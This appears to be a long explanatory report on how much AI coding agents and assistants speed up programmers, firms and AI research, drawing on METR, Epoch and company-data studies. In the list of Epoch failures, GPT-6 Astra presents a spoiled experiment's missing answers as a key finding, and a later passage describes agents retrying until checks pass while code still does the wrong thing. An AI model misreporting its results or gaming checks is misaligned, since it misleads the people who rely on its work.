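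Naam's ratios probably overstate the error in METR's measurements, because the long horizons in the comparison are projected from models' scores on a general index, not measured by METR. The gap is still too large for the projections alone to explain, and Naam finds that it has been growing.

Epoch AI tested whether agents' work is good enough to use by giving models tasks that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Epoch graded each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements.

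*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a second round with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

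The failures were often failures of judgement:

- On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt.
- They had trouble picking out which findings mattered, and preferred their own output to better work by people.
- In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a limit on how much text the tested models could produce. In 22% of runs no answer came back, and Astra presented this as a key finding about the models.
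- Asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read.

A bug in a program usually causes a visible failure, but the spoiled experiment ran to the end and produced a plausible conclusion. Only someone who knew what the result should look like could notice the mistake. So an 82% score doesn't mean that the agent saves 82% of the work, because a person still has to find the other 18%.

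Epoch's test is better evidence about office work in general than about software engineering. Models did better on its coding and data analysis tasks than on its open-ended ones. The "none on any task" result also makes models look less capable than they are, because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task when Fable 5.1 began to get it right most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

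Agents also score low on freelance work, but their scores are rising fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid projects, from architectural drawings to web applications, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. When the index launched, the best agent did so on 2.5%.

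### Work that a machine can check

Agents do far better when a program can check whether their results are right, partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires grading huge numbers of attempts cheaply. Programs can do that for code and maths answers, but research plans need human readers, who can't grade a million of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and where the laboratories had focused their training.

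A check also helps while the agent is working, because the agent can try again when an attempt fails. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, the attempts are independent, and the check is never wrong. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Without a check, the agent has to hand in one attempt, which has a 30% chance of success.

In practice, retrying helps less than this, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. With plenty of retries and a perfect way to check the results, its success rate on tasks near its horizon might have risen from half to about two-thirds.

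Rebuilding the source code of old video games is close to an ideal task for an agent working alone. Games are sold as machine code, which people can hardly read, and hobbyists work backwards from it to code that a programmer could understand and change. They can translate their version back into machine code and use a computer to find exactly where it differs from the original. Nobody has to decide what the game should do, because the original game already shows that.

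Reverse engineering a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI agents, as 404 Media (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. That month decomp.dev, one of their main websites, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. Devin's file migration for the bank, which took about a tenth of the time an engineer would need, was probably a similar task, since the new system could be matched against the old one.

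An agent that retries until the checks pass may still produce code that does the wrong thing in ways the checks don't cover, so METR's reviewers look for such cases. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse on the same kind of work when it is graded for overall quality instead of checked by a program.

### What to look for in a task

Tasks that agents complete alone tend to have a clear goal, an automatic check and little unwritten context. These features usually occur together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The best evidence that the check matters by itself is METR's comparison of the two ways of grading. The evidence on unwritten context is weaker, and comes largely from METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and its comments about new hires. Even on tidy tasks, agents succeed less often as the time a human would need increases.

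At the salon-software company, an agent could probably fix a double-booking bug alone if the bug report included a test that reproduces it. It could probably also move the reminder messages to a new text-message service, because the old messages show what the new ones should look like. Letting clients move their own bookings is harder, even though it may not take more code, because nobody has written down that one large chain of salons never charges a second deposit, and no test covers the night the clocks change.

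An engineer can supply both the rule and the check for the clocks. The rule takes a minute to write down once someone remembers it, and an agent could write the check, but someone has to know to ask for it.

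## Do AI tools make programmers faster?

Most programmers who use AI still do some of the work themselves, so an employer wants to know whether a programmer finishes sooner with the tool than without it. Comparing users with non-users can't answer this, because programmers who choose to use AI may already have been faster. Randomised experiments are better evidence because chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the other differences roughly even out.

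The results are easy to misread, because a task that takes 50% less time means a programmer working twice as fast. Most of the experiments report the change in time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

An $S$ of −0.18 means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, and an $S$ of +0.19 that they took 19% more.

### Copilot in its first years

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from May and June 2022, just before GitHub opened Copilot to everyone. The researchers hired 95 freelancers through Upwork, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and asked all of them to write a simple web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The work was finished when it passed twelve automatic checks, which the freelancers could see. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with faster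 workers earning more.

The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The 95% confidence interval for the saving, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%. These averages cover only the 70 people who finished. More people gave up in the group without Copilot, and if they were slower than those who finished, the real saving was somewhat larger.

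But a small, self-contained program with visible checks is close to the best case for AI, and models can learn from many examples of simple web servers online. Participants did not have to understand an existing product. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at three firms, who were randomly assigned to work with or without a coding assistant. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. This is a much larger sample doing real work, but the measure is looser because the study counted pull requests as tasks. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing any more work.

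### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR designed its first trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list real tasks that needed doing on open-source projects they already worked on. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for about five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed, so nobody could split up or redefine a task to suit the tool.

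The trial covered 246 jobs of about two hours each, between February and June 2025. On jobs randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The recorded time included time spent on any fixes that reviewers asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the AI tasks were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for that.

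The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at forecasting which jobs would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

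Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

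- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for it to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had.

It is less clear why the programmers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but the recordings can't confirm this.

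People have often quoted the 19% as if it applied to programmers in general, which Becker and colleagues warned against. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A reanalysis posted on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what other trials of the same kind might find if results varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. The range ran from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66–79% chance of a slowdown. It depends heavily on the assumption about variation, but it is a fair warning against concluding too much from a study of 16 people.

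### Laboratory tasks and real projects

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. Some studies measured minutes and others counted commits or lines of code, so the meta-analysis converted every result to Hedges' $g$, the average with AI minus the average without it, divided by how much individual results usually vary. The combined $g$ was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of those without.

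That average combines very different results. Laboratory experiments gave a $g$ of 0.73, studies inside companies 0.19, and studies of open-source projects 0.01. Neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the contrast between the 2022 freelancers and METR's developers. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller gains, although that difference could be due to chance.

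Maier and colleagues also report that the combined estimate didn't rise as models improved, and suggest that better models may not drive the gains. That inference is weak because they added studies one at a time to a running average, which would dilute a recent jump. Their studies also stop in 2025, and the most common tool in them was GitHub Copilot. They describe the years of coding assistants well but provide very little evidence about the coding agents that programmers came to rely on from late 2025.

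### Why METR distrusted its own repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, while tools such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. According to METR (2026), it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

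The table converts the trials that measured time to a task that takes 60 minutes by hand.

| Trial | Minutes with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot on one set task, 2022 | 27 | 7 to 47 |
| Cursor and Claude on developers' own tasks, early 2025 | 71 | 61 to 83 |
| Newer tools on own tasks, late 2025, returning developers | 49 | 37 to 65 |
| Newer tools on own tasks, late 2025, new developers | 58 | 51 to 65 |

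The repeat study measured a modest gain, but the result is also consistent with no gain. METR doesn't trust the figure and thinks the real gain was probably larger.

The trial asks developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 a growing share of them refused. One developer from the first trial felt torn between wanting to help and liking to use AI. Those who refuse are presumably the ones who expect to lose the most time by working without AI, so the trial is left with developers who expect to lose less.

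Those who did sign up also chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose an engineer at the salon-software company has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI, five of them take 90 minutes and the other five take 20, so the average is 55 minutes and the true saving is 45%. The engineer doesn't want to do the 20-minute tasks by hand, so holds three of them back from the study. The remaining seven tasks average 70 minutes with AI, and the measured saving falls to 30%. The coin flip worked properly on those seven tasks, but they aren't a fair sample of the engineer's work.

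METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse, because developers had less reason to put up with working without AI. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandoned the most tedious tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would also hide some of the gain.

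Running several agents at once makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. Say a task takes 50 minutes by hand, or 40 with an agent that needs ten minutes of the engineer's attention, and the engineer works on something else for the other 30. Recording 40 minutes gives a saving of 20%, and recording ten gives 80%. METR had to rely on the times people recorded. This error can push the estimate in either direction, whereas the missing people and tasks mostly lower it.

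METR therefore calls its estimate a likely lower bound, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks went missing, which limits the bias. The lower-bound argument assumes that people who expect big gains from AI really get them, and in early 2025 such expectations were wrong on average. In a reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, AI gave a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. Their expectations therefore carried some information, which supports METR's reading, though the gain on those tasks was still far below tenfold.

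### What programmers say they gain

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how AI affected their work. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median estimate of the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR asked the question.

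AI can raise a programmer's speed and the value of their work by different amounts, because people change what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. For example, an engineer with a 40-hour week might have fixed ten bugs at four hours each before using AI. With AI, a bug takes three hours, and a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours takes one. The engineer now fixes 12 bugs and builds four dashboards. The speed-up is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 times, on the old work and 3.2 times on the new mix, which would have taken 128 hours by hand. If a dashboard is worth half as much to the company as a bug fix, the value of the week's work has risen from 10 bug fixes to the equivalent of 14, or 1.4 times, and the engineer could honestly report any of these three gains.

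METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the early-2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR was confident that the two whose work it could inspect were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well have been unusually keen on AI. Respondents also put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference is still a reason for caution.

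Programmers sometimes underestimate how much AI tools help them, so self-reports can't all be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. In the 2022 experiment, the freelancers guessed on average that Copilot improved their productivity by 35%, but the measured improvement was 55.8%. Those who had used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave the same average answer, which suggests that people partly report what they expect of a tool.

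### Comparing one AI with another

If good programmers won't work without AI, an experiment can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a November pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

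Because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back awkward jobs, and counting only active time avoids the problem of how to time agents that run by themselves. But the test is less realistic, because it covers only one task, making a script run faster, and agents do best on work like this that can be scored automatically. The 1.8 figure measures the gain from an older model to a newer one, so it can't be compared with the results of the earlier trials, which tested AI against no AI. If the older model, Opus 4.6, already helped on this task, the gain over working by hand would be larger than 1.8, but METR didn't test that.

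### From a task to a firm

A task-level trial measures how long a programmer takes on work that someone has already chosen, so even a perfect trial leaves out much of what determines a firm's output. METR's trials, for example, left out meetings and planning. If tasks like those in the trials fill half of an engineer's week, an 18% time saving on each frees only 9% of the week.

These trials also measure only the time of the developer who writes the code. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed. A colleague may have to review those lines, and the result wouldn't include any extra time that took.

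The trials also leave out some possible gains from AI. Because the tasks were chosen before they were randomly assigned, the results exclude projects that a firm takes on only because AI has made them cheap. They also miss any gain from an engineer supervising several agents at once, unless the recorded times reflect it. A firm could therefore gain more or less than the task-level figure, and the work it finishes and releases has to be measured separately.

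### Research speed at Anthropic

METR has tried to measure one company as a whole. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They studied AI research, of which programming is only a part.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but notes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold rise in code still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

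A common economic formula illustrates the argument. It calculates output by multiplying the amount of coding by the amount of all other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the output. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, output could rise at most 1.5-fold. The formula gives a higher figure because it assumes extra code can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might try three designs instead of spending a week arguing about which is best.

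Anthropic had also reported from a staff survey that AI made its people four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought that very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and counting a missing answer as a "no".

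METR published the assessment itself in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It looks at how quickly Anthropic's models improve, so it doesn't rely on people's own sense of their productivity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

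*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is the least secure part of the assessment, since there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. Readers also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

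Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for a company to double its rate of AI progress, its staff would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, researchers have to become 3², or nine, times as productive. Cotra estimates that the required speed-up is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

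The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's ten comes from squaring an uncertain number and the 12 is a self-report of the kind that was wrong by about 40 percentage points in early 2025. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and all of it comes from better methods, the same arithmetic gives 1.8², or about 3.2 times.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller acceleration this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the pattern is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

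Anthropic's staff can use those unreleased models in their work before a bank or a salon-software company gets the public versions. Its researchers know their tools unusually well, and much of their work ends in a score that a computer can check, so an ordinary employer would be unwise to plan on the same gains.

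## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Salons pay the software company for features they can use, so the company gains from faster coding only if more features reach the salons. In 2026, three research teams published large studies that followed programmers' work beyond writing code, to merged changes, completed tasks or published releases. The teams couldn't assign AI tools at random, as the trials of single tasks did. They had to choose developers or firms whose records could be used to estimate what would have happened without AI, and most of the doubt about their results comes from that choice.

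### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They had confidential Microsoft records of who used which Copilot feature and when. For other companies' tools, they searched public projects for traces. A developer who adds a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads for instructions, has almost certainly started using Claude Code, and Codex puts its own name at the start of the branch names it creates.

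The researchers paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Non-adopters in the same weeks would have made a poor comparison group, because some were probably using AI without leaving a trace, and by 2025 developers who really weren't using it may have been less active in general. The researchers measured everyone's weekly activity against that person's own average over the previous eleven weeks, and counted the gap that then opened within each pair as the effect of the tool. The table gives this effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

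| Rise in weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The last column adds up the other three. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well, while releases rise by only 30%. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so adding them assumes that the gains are cumulative. The autonomous column counts only work that agents submitted themselves, and it has no release figure because these agents can't publish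 releases.

AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the top rows, but that can't explain why the gains keep shrinking from commits to releases. A more serious worry is that people take up a new tool just when they are about to get busy. To test this, the study ran the same comparison on two products without AI. It found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub subscription, and a 23% rise in commits for Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. If the bias were as large as Docker's whole effect, most of the 109% for interactive agents would remain. Most of autocomplete's 36% would disappear, though that figure is not far from the 26% that Cui and colleagues measured in a randomised experiment.

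Another weakness is the one-year gap between the partners in each pair. Anything that made developers in general busier in late 2025 than in late 2024 would be counted as an effect of the tool. The partners followed similar trends before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change afterwards.

The percentages also describe the average developer on GitHub, who may not resemble the average employee. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, the same as going from 20 to 40. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged fewer than one every two weeks, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 a week. A company's engineers are probably more like the most active quarter.

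The release row is the least reliable. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. The estimate was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish software, or the people who chose it may already have been more likely to do so.

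### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much new software reached the app stores. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 until early 2025. By April 2026 the figure was about 100,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no change.

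The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total was flat or falling in all three large stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

There are two good explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them. The extra apps may be worse, because AI has made it easy to publish barely tested apps. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but phone owners have no more time for apps than before and find them through the same crowded search pages. Ratings are also a crude measure of value, and three months may be too short for a useful app to find users.

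App stores leave out most of the software that businesses pay for, including the salon company's. A bank's internal payment system has no rating and doesn't compete for attention on a phone, so flat usage of app store apps is weak evidence of whether the bank's engineers are delivering more.

### Completed work inside companies

Chen and Stratton cover that missing part using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The data include code changes, calendars and task lists. The August 2026 version of their study covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

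They use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that never adopt it or haven't yet. Suppose adopters go from 100 pull requests a month to 130, while the other firms go from 100 to 107. The tool's estimated effect is 23 pull requests a month, because the adopters would presumably have gained the other seven anyway.

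Comparing firms that adopt at different times is reliable only if the timing has little to do with how fast they are growing. Chen and Stratton argue that it depends largely on how long each firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small trials. Administrative timing does seem to matter. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that a year after their GitHub contracts came up for review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. But firms also have some choice over when to buy. One that expects a big year may buy sooner, which would make the tool look better than it is. A firm in trouble may buy AI in the hope of saving money, which would make the tool look worse.

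Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was clearly different from zero. Coding agents raised lines by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the study counts every engineer at a firm as an adopter from the day the firm starts using the tool, even those who never open it.

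Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a widely used program for shared task lists, and completed "epics", the label for a whole feature or project. Engineers at these firms resolve an issue once the work is running in the live product. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%, so on these estimates, at most about half of the 23% rise in pull requests resulted in completed work.

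Engineers with agents might take on bigger issues, in which case the count would miss the gain. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict from each issue's description how long an engineer would need for it, and the average predicted time didn't change. But neither the prediction nor the count would reflect work that the description leaves out, such as better tests for the same feature. Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time does go into testing and old repairs, and that many firms use AI for low-risk chores instead of the features customers are waiting for. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring such things, so it has a reason to think that firms measure too little, but both suggestions are plausible.

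According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), Chen and Stratton released a revision on 14 November that covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. The figures here are from the version released in August, so they describe firms up to March, when many had used agents for only a few months.

### The queue for review

Code review seems to account for much of the missing gain. After firms adopted agents, Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. The increase in revisions suggests that the changes themselves are worse, or at least harder for reviewers to accept, whereas longer reviews could simply result from more pull requests.

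He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one such queue at a mid-sized company that sells subscriptions to customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

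The company reached that point in the tenth month. Its developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times their monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output barely moved when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more, reaching about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. AI may have caused some of that too, since better review software would help everyone, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

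Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because by 2026 hardly anyone at the company was working without AI, and 36 of the 113 developers in the "never used it" group had submitted pull requests that the company labelled as AI's work. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give an average gain of 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Heavy users tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

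The evidence suggests that people did not cheat to meet this target, which would have been easiest to do by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine upkeep. People also worked slightly more, 15.2 active days a month instead of 14.1, but this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

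The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review soon after the order. The share on which human reviewers left written comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

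The share of merged changes that engineers later undid (reverted) didn't rise. Engineers who opened AI-labelled pull requests didn't have to follow them with unusually many bug fixes either. This is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up. A revert requires someone to notice the problem within a reasonable time, and an engineer who has stopped reading the code is less likely to notice. Code that is merely hard to maintain may not be reverted.

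The study has no release records or task lists, so it tracks work only until the code is merged. The firms Chen and Stratton studied merged more code but finished little more work, and the same could be true here. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. AI fees per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

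### Did the firms need fewer engineers?

Chen and Stratton measured each firm's total staff from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from the people active on Jellyfish. Neither number changed detectably after a firm adopted agents. The estimate for total staff rules out a fall of more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm with 90 engineers could have lost 12 of them because of AI without contradicting the study.

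The design also can't detect a change that affects adopters and other firms equally, because it only measures the difference between them. If software companies everywhere hired less in 2025 because their managers had read the same forecasts, the comparison wouldn't show the drop. Finding out whether programmers as a group lost jobs requires data on the whole economy.

Still, the result limits what a manager can claim, because the study would have detected it if agents had done the jobs of a quarter of a firm's engineers and firms had acted on it. If engineers were coding faster but finished at most 12% more and kept their jobs, the time they saved must have gone elsewhere, and part of it went to reviewing and revising. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, sorted about 17 million issues into tasks that AI can help with, such as reorganising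 code, and tasks that need company knowledge or no code at all. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were of the kind AI helps with, and the share rose by a percentage point after a firm adopted Copilot or Cursor. Engineers were assigned more of the same work instead of the planning and design that sellers often promise.

That finding is about coding assistants and predates most use of agents. Agents may have changed the mix more.

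### The weak-link formula

Economists have a way to describe a chain in which one slow step holds back the rest. In Demirer and colleagues' version, each step combines the work that arrives from the step before with the human effort the step itself needs. With illustrative weights of one half each, output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,A^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is what AI contributes and $H$ is what people contribute. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too.

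The exponent comes from the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, it can't, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right shoes. Above 1, enough of one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, fairly close to the shoe example, so the exponent is $(\sigma - 1)/\sigma = -0.75/0.25 = -3$.

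Suppose AI contributes 2.8 times as much, in line with the 180% rise in commits, while people contribute the same as before. Then $2.8^{-3}$ is about 0.046, the bracket comes to 0.023 + 0.5 = 0.523, and output is $0.523^{-1/3}$, or 1.24. The 180% increase in AI's contribution raises output by only 24%. If $A$ grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches $0.5^{-1/3}$, or 1.26, so no amount of AI can raise output by more than 26% while human input stays fixed.

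Starting from $A = 2.8$, ten times as much AI would raise output from 1.24 to 1.26, while 10% more human effort would raise it to 1.36.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of $\sigma$. The METR researcher who argued that an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implied a doubling of output used a formula with $\sigma$ equal to 1. With the same numbers, and coding again a third of the job, the weak-link formula gives a 14% rise in output. People who disagree about how much AI speeds up a company are often assuming different values of $\sigma$ without saying so.

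Demirer and colleagues got 0.25 by fitting the model to the autocomplete column of their table. The equal weights above were only an illustration, and the fit puts three quarters of the weight on the incoming work and one quarter on human effort. The formula then turns autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code into gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). That is a good match, but a model with two adjustable numbers has a fair chance of matching five figures that mostly decrease, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive.

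The fitted version gives a smaller gain than the illustration. Because the gain has to pass through five steps, an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly the increase autocomplete had already produced in 2022.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows for any tool that only writes code. The researchers attribute this to agents also helping with later steps, by writing up changes and preparing pull requests. If AI could supply unlimited pull requests, the same formula would allow 32% more releases, because only two human steps would be left. Any given tool can still raise releases only so far, but that limit has been rising as tools take over later steps.

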